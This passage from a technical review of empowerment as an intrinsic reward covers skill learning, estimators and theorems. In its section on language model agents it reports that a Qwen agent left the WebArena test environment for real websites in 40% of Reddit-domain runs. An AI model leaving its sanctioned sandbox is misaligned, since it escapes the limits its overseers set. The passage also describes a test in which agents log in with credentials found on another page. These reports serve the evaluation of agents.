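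The last result is weaker than it looks, because Massari and colleagues used one-sided tests and chose the direction of the tests after seeing the learning curves. They also tuned the networks by hand for each task, and they call their results preliminary. The experiment gives good evidence that the bonus can help on one task, but it doesn't show why. A difference between two partly trained predictors can be large simply because one has learned faster than the other.

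### Scoring actions before choosing one

Kobayashi, whose method uses empowerment only to choose which actions to try, also compares two predictions. For each of 256 candidate actions, a model predicts the most likely next state s′, and the action receives the score

log [p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s)] + p(s′ | s) / p(s′ | s, a) − 1

The first term estimates the transmitted information and can be negative for a single outcome. The rest of the formula keeps the score from falling below zero. This correction averages to zero over many outcomes of the action, so it would not bias the estimate. But Kobayashi evaluates only one outcome per action, to keep the calculation fast and stable, so the correction does not cancel.

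As a result, the score can be higher for unreliable actions. Suppose two equally common actions have outcomes centred on the same spot, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with 1. The precise action's outcome distribution diverges from the average by 0.50 nats, compared with 0.37 for the other. At the spot, however, the precise action scores 0.15 and the unreliable one 2.8, because that state is much less likely under the unreliable action than it is on average.

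The model that ignores the action learns from a replay buffer, so it reflects a mixture of earlier policies. The score also doesn't measure how many options an agent will have in the next state. Kobayashi's mixed results on locomotion are therefore evidence about whether trying distinctive actions helps exploration, and only indirectly about empowerment.

### Measuring agents without rewarding them

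Effective empowerment depends on the policy, so it can show which of two agents is more capable even when they have the same actions and sensors, and therefore the same empowerment in each state. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use it to evaluate language model agents, without rewarding the agents for it. For each state an agent visits, they measure the mutual information between its next action and the state it is in a random number of steps later, then average over the visited states.

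Counting outcomes doesn't work well for text, because the same state can have many descriptions. EELMA instead turns the text into vectors and trains two contrastive critics. One scores possible future observations given the current observation and action, and the other given the current observation alone. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels out how common each future observation is in general, so the difference estimates log [p(s₊ | s, a) / p(s₊ | s)], where s₊ is the future state.

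The technique comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which uses the estimate to train an assistant. The estimate may be off by an unknown constant, which does not change the best policy but does matter when comparing agents. Song and colleagues note that the leftover error can vary with the observation and the action. Some of their estimates are negative, although the true quantity never is.

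In text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with values obtained by counting. When a language model paraphrased the observations, counting had typical errors of 0.30 bits in the gridworld and 0.44 bits in the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA.

They also used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to estimate the most information any agent could transmit. As they added boxes to the gridworld or disks to the puzzle, the agents achieved a smaller share of this maximum and earned lower task rewards. The gap between effective and potential empowerment is useful in an evaluation, even though it is a flaw in a reward. Removing the instruction to reason before acting lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

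Song and colleagues expect effective empowerment to track average performance over many goals. They adapt a proof that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on average reward if rewards are spread uniformly over states and the agent is approximately rational, though realistic tasks may not meet these conditions. They compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and a Qwen model on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. Empowerment and task reward were strongly correlated in three of four domains, but unrelated in the shopping domain. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the rank correlation was a modest 0.39, compared with −0.04 to 0.16 for simple measures of diversity.

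Some failures show what the measure counts as influence. In 40% of its runs in the Reddit domain, the Qwen model left the test environment for real websites, which raised its empowerment without helping it complete the tasks. In a customer-service test where all models failed at least 93% of the time, smaller models invented invalid commands and received varied error messages. EELMA counted these messages as outcomes the models had controlled.

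The measure also depends on giving agents different goals. An agent that always took the same route to one goal would transmit no information, however competent it was. If its goals vary and the estimator is not given them in advance, its actions provide information about where it is going. An agent that writes down its destination before setting off gets credit for the note, even if the note has no effect on where it ends up. Over several steps, effective empowerment can therefore reflect an agent's plans as well as the effects of its actions.

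Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure can be used to detect when an agent gains access to more of a system. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find the credentials on another page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing a valid password had an average estimated empowerment of 0.15 bits, compared with −0.11 for an invalid one, although the agent received no reward for logging in. The difference for usernames was not statistically significant, partly because the agent typed only 22 invalid ones.

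## Can learned skills stand in for action sequences?

Learned skills can stand in for action sequences, and in unpredictable surroundings they give a better measure of an agent's control, because a skill can respond to what happens along the way. The input to the channel is then a label z, for example a number from 1 to 30, and a policy π(a | s, z) determines what the agent does in each state given that label. But the agent has to learn this policy, so the channel changes while the agent is measuring it.

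Labels also greatly reduce the number of inputs. An agent with five actions and 20 steps has about 95 trillion action sequences. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, tested skill learning in a small grid world where all these sequences lead to only 103 cells, so 103 labels are enough.

### A floor where fixed plans fail

Gregor and colleagues built a grid world that shows how inaccurate estimates of a state's empowerment can be when they are based on open-loop action sequences. A narrow corridor leads to an open square with a checkerboard floor. On one colour the agent can safely move only left or right, and on the other only up or down. Any other action sends it to a trap it rarely escapes. Moves also fail at random, so an agent that acts without observing its surroundings soon loses track of which colour it is on.

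The exact open-loop empowerment for sequences of one to six actions was very low inside the square and fell as the sequences grew longer, because a longer plan is more likely to end in the trap. As on the Windy Bridge, an agent that seeks open-loop empowerment would stay in the cramped part. With skills, the agent could check the colour before each move, and it learned to reach different parts of the square.

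### Variational Intrinsic Control

Gregor and colleagues call their method Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC). A skill runs until the policy chooses a special termination action, and the outcome s′ is the state at that moment. The agent then receives the reward

r = log q(z | s, s′) − log p(z | s)

Here s is the state where the skill began, q is a decoder that infers the skill from the two states, and p(z | s) is the source distribution over skills. The average reward is the variational lower bound on the mutual information between skill and outcome. Training repeats these steps:

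1. Draw a skill z from the source.
2. Follow π(a | s, z) until the skill ends in s′.
3. Train the decoder to give z a higher probability for this pair of states.
4. Calculate r and use it to improve the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. If the source is not fixed, make skills with high rewards more likely.

The algorithm also keeps a running estimate of the average reward from each starting state, which makes learning more stable. This estimate also approximates the state's empowerment.

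For example, suppose the first of three skills leads to state x and the other two lead to y. If the agent picks the skills equally often and the decoder is exact, the first skill gets a reward of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The other two get 0.58 bits each, because the decoder gives each of them a probability of 1/2 after y. The average is 0.92 bits.

The agent can raise the average reward to 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow, by choosing the first skill half the time. Or it can change the third skill so that it leads to a new state w, and the reward for each skill is then 1.58 bits. With a fixed set of action sequences, the agent can only change how often it chooses each one, because the environment determines where each sequence leads.

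In the test with 30 equally likely skills, the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after 20% of its steps, and each skill had a 5% chance of ending at each step. Gregor and colleagues trained the policy by Q-learning. After training, different skills took the agent to different small regions of the grid, despite the random pushes.

### Whole trajectories as skills

With 30 labels, the agent can transmit at most 4.9 bits, even in a room where it could reliably reach 100 cells and so transmit 6.64 bits. Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, points out that the right number of labels is hard to choose in advance because it depends on the size of the state space and the dynamics, which the agent doesn't know.

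A second algorithm by Gregor and colleagues avoids the choice by treating each complete trajectory of states and actions as a skill. The reward is the sum, over all steps, of

log [ q(a | history, s′) / π(a | history) ]

where s′ is again the final state. This rewards actions that the final state makes easier to infer.

Kwon shows that in a random environment, this reward omits part of the mutual information between trajectory and final state. The missing part is the sum of

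log [ p(next state | history, a, s′) / p(next state | history, a) ]

Kwon calls the omission a bias and proposes two ways to correct it. One learns both transition probabilities directly, which requires knowing the number of states. The other adds Gaussian noise to the states and fits a mixture of Gaussians, so it doesn't need that number.

Whether the omission is an error depends on what should count as control. Suppose an agent at the random teleporter takes one action, lands in one of 100 equally likely cells and stops. The original reward is 0, because the destination provides no information about the action. The missing term is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, because the final state identifies which of the 100 possible jumps occurred. A trajectory includes the outcomes of random events, so it always determines the final state, and Kwon's corrected objective equals the entropy of that state.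 This objective therefore rewards the agent for variety due to chance, which the original definition of empowerment excludes.

### Why the agent can choose skills uniformly

VIC can learn its source, but most later methods use a fixed, uniform one. A uniform source doesn't lower the maximum when the labels are continuous, according to the result by Ji and colleagues mentioned earlier.

Their proof uses a function that turns uniform labels into any desired source. For example, the agent can draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and follow skill A if u is below 0.6 and skill B otherwise. Since u affects the outcome only through the choice of skill, it shares as much information with the outcome as the skill does. The full maximisation also allows a uniform source, so the two maxima are equal.

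This relabelling argument fails for a small, finite set of labels, as in the noisy choice between two actions. The counterexample from Ji and colleagues has the same numbers as that example, but the agent can also assign each label any mix of the two actions. Mixing doesn't increase the information, because mutual information is convex in the channel, so with a uniform source the best choice is still one pure action per label. Adding a third label raises the information from 0.311 to 0.317 bits, because two labels can then share the more dependable action.

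The result concerns the best achievable value, not how easily an agent finds it. During training, a uniform source has the advantage of giving every skill equal practice. A learned source favours skills that already earn high rewards, so the others may never get enough practice to become useful.

### Skills from a single starting point

VIC learns skills and estimates empowerment, but its reward doesn't make the agent move to a more empowered state. Ji and colleagues point out that this is true of skill-learning methods in general. These methods maximise effective empowerment, usually from one fixed starting state.

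Suppose an agent starts every trial in the corner of the 10 by 10 room and has five steps. It can earn at most 4.39 bits from there, compared with 5.88 from the middle. But a skill that ends nearer the middle earns no more than one that ends against a wall, provided the decoder recognises both equally well. The reward therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the middle, and training gives it no practice in what it could do from there.

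An agent that seeks potential empowerment has to compare many starting states and needs a good set of skills for each. Ji and colleagues allow for this by letting the policy depend on the state where the skill began. VIC includes the starting state in both its source and its decoder, so its empowerment estimates could serve as a reward for a second policy, which Gregor and colleagues describe as one possible use. Strouse and colleagues note that later methods often drop the starting state from the source. In their grid world, every episode begins in the top left corner and the decoder receives only the final state.

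### When the decoder discourages exploration

Gregor and colleagues found that an undertrained decoder tends to give low rewards in new states. In the example with three skills, a decoder that has never seen w might give each skill a probability of 1/3 there. The third skill then earns 0 bits in w, less than the 0.58 it earns in y, so the agent returns to y before the decoder can learn to recognise the skill in w.

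Strouse and colleagues trace the problem to two kinds of uncertainty that the reward treats alike. In y, the decoder is unsure because two skills really do lead there, and only a change in the policy can fix that. In w, it is unsure because it lacks data, and further visits would be enough. They separate the two by training several decoders from different random starting values. In a familiar state the decoders agree, even if they agree that the skill is ambiguous. In a new state they tend to disagree. The bonus is

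(entropy of the averaged prediction) − (average entropy of the separate predictions)

The bonus is the information that learning the true skill would give about which decoder is right. It is never negative, because the average of several predictions has at least as much entropy as the predictions have on average. Strouse and colleagues' method, DISDAIN, adds the bonus, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the usual reward.

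Suppose that in w, one of two decoders gives the three skills probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, while the other gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Their average is 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so the third skill earns 0.43 bits. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1.37 bits and each separate prediction has 0.92, so the bonus is the difference, 0.45 bits. With a weight of 1, the total is 0.88 bits, more than the 0.58 that the skill earns in y, where the decoders agree and the bonus is zero. The correction depends on the decoders disagreeing in w. If both gave every skill a probability of 1/3 there, the bonus would be zero.

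In the grid world with four rooms, agents without a bonus learned fewer than 30 distinguishable skills and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN, they explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, with the best runs reaching about 90 of the possible 103. In bits, skills increased from at most 4.9 to about 6.5, out of a maximum of 6.7. Using several decoders without the bonus helped only slightly, while a simple bonus for rarely visited cells worked about as well as DISDAIN. The learning curves cover only the best 10 of 20 runs for each method.

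The difference between the two kinds of bonus is clearer on 57 Atari games, where agents learned from the screen and had 64 labels. Counting visits is impractical there, so Strouse and colleagues compared DISDAIN with random network distillation (RND), a standard novelty bonus that rewards observations where a trained network poorly predicts the output of a fixed random network. DISDAIN increased the number of skills across the suite but slowed learning modestly. RND did not help significantly at any weight, and it was harmful once it was about as large as the skill reward. Strouse and colleagues suggest that RND suits fixed task rewards better than a skill reward that keeps changing during training.

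The DISDAIN bonus fades as the decoders get more data, so it doesn't permanently distort the objective, but it may fade too soon. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) calls it a consumable resource, because the first skills to reach a new region use up the decoders' disagreement there. Skills that are still confined to familiar regions then get little extra reward for reaching the new one.

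### Learning skills from recordings

These methods train the decoder on trials in which the agent knows which skill it followed. Recordings of another agent's behaviour have no skill labels, and that agent may not have been following skills. Garg and colleagues therefore don't use a decoder. They learn where each of 50 skills would lead and use this to calculate how distinguishable the skills are.

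The method learns the state occupancy of each skill, which is the distribution of the state S₊ after a random stopping time. Occupancies satisfy a recursion like the one for ordinary values:

p_z(s₊ | s, a) = (1 − γ) × [1 if s₊ = s, otherwise 0] + γ × average of p_z(s₊ | s′)

The first term covers the case where the agent stops immediately. Otherwise, the agent moves to s′ and continues with skill z. Temporal-difference learning adjusts the left side towards the right side, using one recorded transition at a time. The transition supplies only s, a and s′, and the learned policy determines what the skill would do next. A single transition can therefore help train all 50 skills, whatever the original agent was trying to do.

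Suppose a corridor has three cells, A, B and C, and a skill always moves the agent right until it reaches C, then keeps it there. With γ = 0.9, the probability of stopping in C is 1 from C itself, 0.9 from B and 0.81 from A. To calculate these probabilities, the method needs one recording each of moving from A to B, moving from B to C and staying in C, but no recording has to cover the whole trip.

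In continuous environments, neural networks represent these occupancies. They compress states into vectors of 256 numbers and model each skill's future states as a Gaussian around a point in that space. A Gaussian is easy to sample from, but it can only approximate a skill whose future states form several separate groups.

The effective empowerment of the skills in state s is then the average, over skills and their futures, of

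log [ p_z(s₊ | s) / average of p_z′(s₊ | s) over all 50 skills ]

To improve the skills, the method estimates how this number would change if one skill chose a different next action in s and every skill then behaved as before. It then changes the policy in the direction that increases the number. For example, if two skills both turn left at a junction, sending one of them right makes their futures easier to distinguish. A penalty keeps the skills close to recorded actions, because the occupancy estimates are unreliable for unrecorded ones.

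After a million training steps, the effective empowerment of the skills in each state is the estimate of E(s). With 50 skills and γ = 0.99, the estimate can't exceed 5.6 bits. The same set of skills also has to work from every starting state, which can lower the estimate further.

### Why the skills need noise

Without noise, the estimate would often reach its maximum, as it did in Jung and colleagues' noiseless simulations. Fifty paths a millimetre apart may never share a state, so they could score as highly as 50 paths to different rooms.

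Garg and colleagues add Gaussian noise of a fixed size to every action. Each skill then covers a neighbourhood around its path, and skills whose neighbourhoods overlap transmit less information. If the agent could adjust the noise, it could reduce the noise to make its skills easier to distinguish, and the problem would return.

In theory, the size of the action noise determines how far apart two futures must be to count as different. Yet in an ant maze, the average estimate hardly changed when the noise varied by a factor of 1,000. This may be because the Gaussian model of the future already blurs neighbouring states, so the action noise matters less than it should in theory.

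### Maps without a reference value

Garg and colleagues tested the estimator on OGBench, a benchmark that combines goal-reaching tasks with recorded data. For a simulated four-legged ant in a maze, the estimate was highest at the two corridor junctions and low in dead ends. It dropped sharply at the entrances to one-way teleporters with random exits. In a task with a ball, the estimate was highest when the ant was right beside the ball and fell as soon as the ant kicked the ball away.

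For a robot arm with a cube, the estimate rose as the gripper approached and grasped the cube, then fell while the arm carried it. Garg and colleagues explain that the gripper has to stay closed to keep control of the cube, which leaves the arm with fewer options. The estimate rose again as the arm lowered and released the cube.

Calculating the true empowerment in these continuous environments is infeasible, so the researchers could only check whether the maps looked sensible. They also adapted four earlier kinds of estimator to recorded data, and none gave a comparable map. A contrastive critic captured the broad pattern, but noisily. A second contrastive version, which drew comparison actions from an imitation of the recorded behaviour, failed. The Donsker–Varadhan estimate was practically unbounded. A method that assigned one of 15 labels to each recorded pair of starting and later states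 gave its maximum value almost everywhere.

The comparison is uneven. The first three estimators measured how much the *recorded* actions affected the future, which is the effective empowerment of whoever made the recordings, so they would have given a different map even without estimation errors. The fourth assigned labels after seeing the outcome, so it could sort random outcomes into 15 recognisable groups. At a teleporter, for instance, it could give each exit its own label even though the agent can't influence which exit it takes. This may explain why so many states reached the ceiling.

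### A bonus that lets the agent leave

After this training, Garg and colleagues freeze the estimate and use it to help a new agent explore. Rewarding the agent with E(s) in every state could keep it in the most empowered state it finds, even when its goal is elsewhere. So they train a network to predict the highest empowerment on the trajectory that contains a given state and action.

Suppose two trajectories start in a state with 1 bit of empowerment and then reach a junction with 5 bits. One stays there for three more steps, and the other goes down a side corridor where each state has 2 bits.

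| Trajectory | Estimated empowerment along the way | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the junction | 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 21 bits | 5 bits |
| Continue into the corridor | 1, 5, 2, 2, 2 | 12 bits | 5 bits |

A reward per state gives the agent more for staying at the junction. The maximum over the trajectory is the same whether the agent stays or moves on, because it includes earlier states. However, an action can get credit for a peak it didn't cause. The network's only inputs are the current state and action, so it also predicts a high value for actions that usually follow a visit to the junction.

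The policy maximises a weighted sum of this prediction, progress towards the goal and the randomness of its actions. The weight of the bonus shrinks to zero by the middle of training, so the final objective doesn't include it.

### Results with and without the bonus

The base agent used contrastive RL, which learns to reach goals by predicting which states come later in the same trajectory. The agent received no signal until it reached the goal, and half of its training data came from the recordings. Garg and colleagues tested nine combinations of task and dataset, with five random seeds each.

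| Task | Possible goals | Datasets where the bonus helped | Datasets with similar results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant walks through a maze | 25 | long goal-directed runs; short segments | near-random exploration |
| Point moves through a maze with teleporters | 41 | short segments | long goal-directed runs |
| Ant pushes a ball | 8 | none | long goal-directed runs; short segments |
| Robot arm moves a cube | 30 | goal-directed play; noisy actions | none |

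The bonus led to faster learning and better performance in five cases and made little difference in the other four. Combining it with the RND bonus worked better than RND alone in the ant maze, teleporter and cube tasks. In the ant maze and cube tasks, it also sped up SUPE, a method that learns skills from recordings and reuses them during exploration.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers tried three weights for the bonus in each case and reported the best. The base agent had no such weight to tune, so this comparison somewhat favours the bonus. With the cube, for example, the smallest weight helped only slightly. The ball task also gives reason not to judge the estimator by its maps. Its map was one of the clearest, with a peak right beside the ball, but the bonus brought no gain. The researchers did not include the four adapted estimators in these exploration tests, so it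 is unclear whether a cruder map would have helped as much.

### What freezing leaves unsolved

Freezing keeps the empowerment values fixed while the new agent learns. The predicted maximum still changes as the agent produces new trajectories, much as an ordinary value estimate does.

Earlier in training, however, the skills and the estimate still depend on each other. The occupancy networks predict where the current skills lead, and the skills change to increase the information those networks predict. Both change at every training step, so an error in one can cause errors in the other.

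The ball task shows how the data can distort the result. In the dataset of short segments, the ant was mostly dribbling whenever it was near the ball. When Garg and colleagues made the penalty for departing from recorded actions ten times as strong, every skill dribbled there and none walked away. The skills became indistinguishable beside the ball, and the map showed a low point where it had previously peaked.

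## Do high-empowerment states help with exploration and later tasks?

High-empowerment states are useful starting points for later tasks in small worlds where every state is equally likely to be rewarded. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove a minimum benefit under these conditions and show how the guarantee fails without them. Schneider and colleagues found that pre-training a policy on empowerment in grid worlds speeds up later learning with simple algorithms, but not clearly with PPO. The case that high-empowerment states help with exploration is weaker, because an agent can keep a lot of control and still miss an important fact about its world.

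### Empowerment as a radius

The state occupancy of a skill is a list of probabilities, one for each state, so one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per state. All the occupancies that an agent can produce from state s form a set P(s). With finitely many states, this set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Ji and colleagues prove that

E(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of D(p ‖ q)

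where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula looks for the distribution q whose divergence from the farthest reachable occupancy is as small as possible. This resembles drawing the smallest circle around a set of points, and the empowerment is the radius of the circle. The centre is the average occupancy of the best skills, and each of these skills lies exactly on the edge.

In the earlier example of a noisy choice between two actions, action 1 always leads to x, so its outcome distribution is (1, 0). Action 2 leads to x or y with equal chance, which gives (0.5, 0.5). The reachable set is the line between these points. Its centre is (0.8, 0.2), because both endpoints have a divergence of 0.322 bits from it, which is also the empowerment. This equality is the geometric form of the Kuhn–Tucker condition from earlier. The ordinary midpoint, (0.75, 0.25), is not the centre, because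 the divergences from it are 0.415 bits for action 1 and 0.208 bits for action 2.

Ji and colleagues describe high-empowerment states as central. The centre in the theorem is a distribution over future states, so a state is central if the futures available from it are spread widely around their average, wherever the state is on a map.

### A key in a hallway

In a 5 by 5 grid with walls, the agent starts at the bottom of a hallway with a key at the top. It cannot enter the rest of the grid without the key. An agent trained to seek empowerment picked up the key and then moved to the middle square of the grid. Whether the agent holds the key is part of the state, so the middle square with the key and the middle square without it are different states. They are equally central on a map, but the agent can reach many more places when it has the key.

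Ji and colleagues had to approximate the empowerment values, because even an open 5 by 5 grid with five actions has up to 5²⁵ corners, about 300 quadrillion. For each starting state in the key experiment, they drew 1,000 random reward vectors and found the occupancy that earned the most under each, which is always a corner. They then ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on these corners. Using only the sampled corners can underestimate the true value but never overestimate it.

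### Why doorways score highly

In the two-room grid described earlier, empowerment was highest at the doorway when the agent looked far enough ahead. A second result helps explain this. Suppose the agent repeatedly starts from state s and follows a skill until a random stopping time. If it picks a new skill at random for each attempt, it needs an average of 1/p(s₊ | s) attempts to stop in a particular state s₊. If it uses skill z every time, it needs an average of 1/p(s₊ | s, z). Empowerment is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first number to the second, for the best set of skills.

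For example, if eight skills lead reliably to eight different places, the agent's empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An agent that picks skills at random needs eight attempts on average to reach a given place, and committing to the right skill reduces this to one. At a doorway, the choice of skill determines which room the agent ends up in, so committing to a skill saves many attempts.

These numbers count fresh attempts, not steps in the environment. Ji and colleagues also analyse an agent that picks each new skill wherever the last one stopped. The corresponding measure for this agent is the average reduction in temporal distance, a form of travel time that also works in continuous spaces. This reduction was also high at the doorways.

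### The value of a choice of skills

The main positive result concerns an agent that has learned a set of skills from state s before it knows its task. Someone then assigns a random reward to every state, and the agent follows whichever skill earns the most. Its average result is

J(s) = average over rewards of [ max over z of the average reward under skill z ]

Each state's reward is an independent Gaussian with a mean of zero, so any skill chosen in advance earns zero on average. J therefore measures only the benefit of being able to choose. In the simplest case, the variance of each reward equals the number of states, so splitting a state into two identical halves does not change the distribution of returns.

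Ji and colleagues prove that

J(s) ≥ I(Z; S₊ | s) / 2.02

with the information in nats. If the skills achieve the state's empowerment, the benefit is therefore at least about half the empowerment. The proof has two steps:

1. Take any one skill and compare its return with the average return of all the skills. The best skill earns at least as much as the better of these two. If the difference between them has a standard deviation of d, taking the better one gains d/√(2π) on average.
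2. The skills can transmit a lot of information only if their occupancies are far from the average occupancy. Specifically, the information is at most about 0.805 times the root mean square of d.

Combining the two steps gives the constant, since 0.805 × √(2π) is 2.02.

The guarantee can be far below the actual benefit. Suppose each of K skills leads with certainty to its own outcome, and ignore the time spent in the starting state:

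| Outcomes | Information | Guaranteed benefit | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 nats | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.39 nats | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 2.77 nats | 1.37 | 7.06 |

In their experiments, Ji and colleagues found that the bound loosened as they added outcomes and tightened as actions became more reliable. The bound is most informative for agents with strong control over a few outcomes.

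The theorem applies to finite worlds and to rewards that favour no state in advance. It also assumes that the agent can identify its best skill as soon as the task is known. The bound leaves out the trials an agent would need if it had to test its skills one by one. The result is therefore a partial proof of the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, and it doesn't establish how fast an agent learns.

### Two clear outcomes or three blurred ones

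A lower bound does not guarantee that a state with more empowerment is better. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two starting states. In the first, two skills each reach their own outcome with certainty, so empowerment is 1 bit. In the second, three skills each reach their own outcome 77% of the time (23/30) and otherwise reach one of the other two outcomes, so empowerment is 0.57 bits. Yet the expected benefit is 0.95 from the second state and 0.80 from the first.

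These benefits depend on how the example scales the rewards. The variance equals the number of outcomes, so the rewards vary more in the three-outcome case. If both starting states belonged to one world, every reward would have the same variance. With a variance of 1, the clear pair would narrowly win, by 0.56 to 0.55. But the conclusion survives a small change to the numbers. If the three skills succeed 80% of the time, the state with three outcomes is better on either scale:

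| | Two outcomes, 100% reliable | Three outcomes, 77% reliable | Three outcomes, 80% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.57 bits | 0.66 bits |
| Benefit, variance equal to number of outcomes | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Benefit, variance of 1 for every outcome | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The reversal is possible because noise affects the two measures differently. Having a third option raises the expected reward of the best option, and occasional failures reduce this gain only in proportion to how often they occur. Failures reduce the information much more sharply because they make it hard to infer from an outcome which skill the agent chose.

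### Many skills in a tiny space

In continuous spaces, empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit shrinks to zero. Ji and colleagues construct a world where each of K skills moves the agent in one step to a different point and keeps it there. All the points lie inside a ball of radius ε. Each endpoint identifies the skill that led to it, so the empowerment is γ log K, however small the ball is. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the average rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε.

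For example, 1,000 skills whose endpoints lie within a millimetre of a central point give an empowerment of 9.0 bits when γ = 0.9. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, no choice of skill can improve the average reward by more than 0.0018. With a continuous range of skills, the empowerment is infinite, but this limit stays the same.

Noise in the actions keeps empowerment finite, but it helps with a task only if the differences that remain also matter to the reward. This can fail in practice. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues describe a version of their method in which a simulated four-legged robot learned tiny, distinguishable movements that gave a high information estimate without meaningful behaviour.

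### Tasks that favour some states

Real tasks are usually more likely to reward some states than others. Ji and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to rewards with any covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each state's reward varies and which rewards vary together. The guarantee is then multiplied by √λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ and equals the variance of the rewards in the direction where they vary least. If some weighted combination of the states' rewards never varies, λ is zero and the guarantee disappears.

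The actual benefit can also be zero. Suppose K skills leave the starting state immediately and go to K different rooms. The empowerment is γ log K, which grows without limit as K increases. But if the task's reward depends only on whether the agent has left the starting state, every skill earns the same reward, so being able to choose between the rooms doesn't help.

Rewarding a robot for running forwards is an extreme case of a reward that favours some states, since many joint positions and directions of movement are irrelevant to the task. Empowerment still rewards the agent for controlling them. This is consistent with the conflict between task reward and empowerment that Leibfried and colleagues suspected on simulated robots, though neither paper tested the connection.

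### Training on empowerment first

The theorem assumes that the agent keeps its skills and just picks one of them. Schneider and colleagues instead trained a single policy to seek empowerment, then continued training it to reach a goal. Their agents could move in four directions or wait in a grid world, and each episode lasted 32 steps.

The experiments compared five algorithms. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, makes actions more likely if high returns followed them. A second version subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, to make the updates less noisy. The other three were a simple actor-critic method, DQN, and PPO, a more advanced actor-critic method that limits the size of each policy change.

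The REINFORCE and simple actor-critic agents received only their own position and trained separately on every possible goal, for 835 runs per algorithm. PPO and DQN received images showing both the agent and the goal, and the goal changed between episodes.

With REINFORCE, agents pre-trained on empowerment needed less experience to learn the goals than agents starting from scratch. The baseline made all agents learn faster, but the pre-trained agents kept their advantage. The advantage was smaller for actor-critic, and PPO showed no clear improvement. The evidence for DQN is less certain because the text reports faster learning and better final performance, but the caption of the learning curves describes the differences for both PPO and DQN as comparatively minor.

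Schneider and colleagues also used REINFORCE to compare discounted empowerment with empowerment over fixed horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps. Every version helped, but very short and very long horizons helped less. Discounted empowerment did best, and its results depended little on the discount λ. Five-step empowerment also helped REINFORCE, the only algorithm tested, in a second grid where the agent slipped sideways on 20% of its moves.

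### What might explain the gains

Schneider and colleagues suggest that pre-training acts like variance reduction, which would explain why it helps least with algorithms that already reduce noise. They did not test this directly. The comparison between algorithms is also uneven, because PPO and DQN had different inputs and a different training task from the other three. Pre-training may help for a simpler reason: the agent starts by moving to a well-connected area, from which it is more likely to reach the goal.

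Another experiment makes the geometric explanation less convincing. It compared a policy trained to seek high-empowerment states with one trained to imitate the source distribution that achieves each state's empowerment. Both beat training from scratch, but the policy that sought empowerment learned faster. The geometry seems to favour imitation instead as a starting point for later tasks, because the average outcome of the source distribution lies at the centre of the reachable set.

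The gains also don't account for the steps used in pre-training. With REINFORCE, pre-training took 16 million steps, as many as each later run. One pre-trained policy can serve many goals, so the number of extra steps per goal can be small, but the experiment doesn't show that pre-training reduces the total for an agent with only one task. It also doesn't show that empowerment is better than other intrinsic rewards, since Schneider and colleagues compared it only with training from scratch.

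The most important limitation is that the researchers calculated empowerment exactly, by counting reachable states in the deterministic grid and using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm in the slippery one. Both methods require the true dynamics, which would also have been enough to plan a route to any goal. The experiment therefore tests the value of a correct empowerment reward, but not whether a learned estimate would still help despite its errors. The researchers leave efficient estimation at larger scale to future work.

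### An alarm and a responsive display

An agent also needs to find out how its world works, and this can conflict with keeping control. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct a simple example. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes:

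- **Inspection** reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches the display off.
- **Play** doesn't reveal this, but keeps the display on. The agent's buttons determine which digit appears, and a fair coin determines its colour.

After the start, the agent's observations alternate between the display and the alarm. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes but can't influence it.

The empowerment here is open-loop, and only the last observation counts as the outcome. When that observation comes from an active display, the agent can choose between two digits, so its empowerment is 1 bit. When it comes from the alarm or a dark display, the empowerment is zero. Play therefore earns half a bit per step on average, while inspection earns nothing after the first step. If a policy inspects with probability s, its long-run average is

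(1 − s)/2 bits per step

The only way to maximise this is to set s to zero and never inspect. The same is true for discounted returns and action sequences of any fixed length.

### What the agent misses

Viteri and colleagues compare policies by whether the records of one could be used to reproduce what another would have seen. Someone with an inspecting agent's records can simulate the playing agent by copying the alarm observations and generating the digits and colours from the display's known rule. The reverse is impossible, because a playing agent's records don't contain the result of the inspection.

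After any period of silence, the alarm might still ring later or might never ring. Suppose someone uses the silent records to guess, with probability g, that it will ring, and otherwise guesses that it won't. The guess is wrong with probability g if the alarm never rings, and with probability 1 − g if it rings later. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so in the worst case the records are no better than a coin toss.

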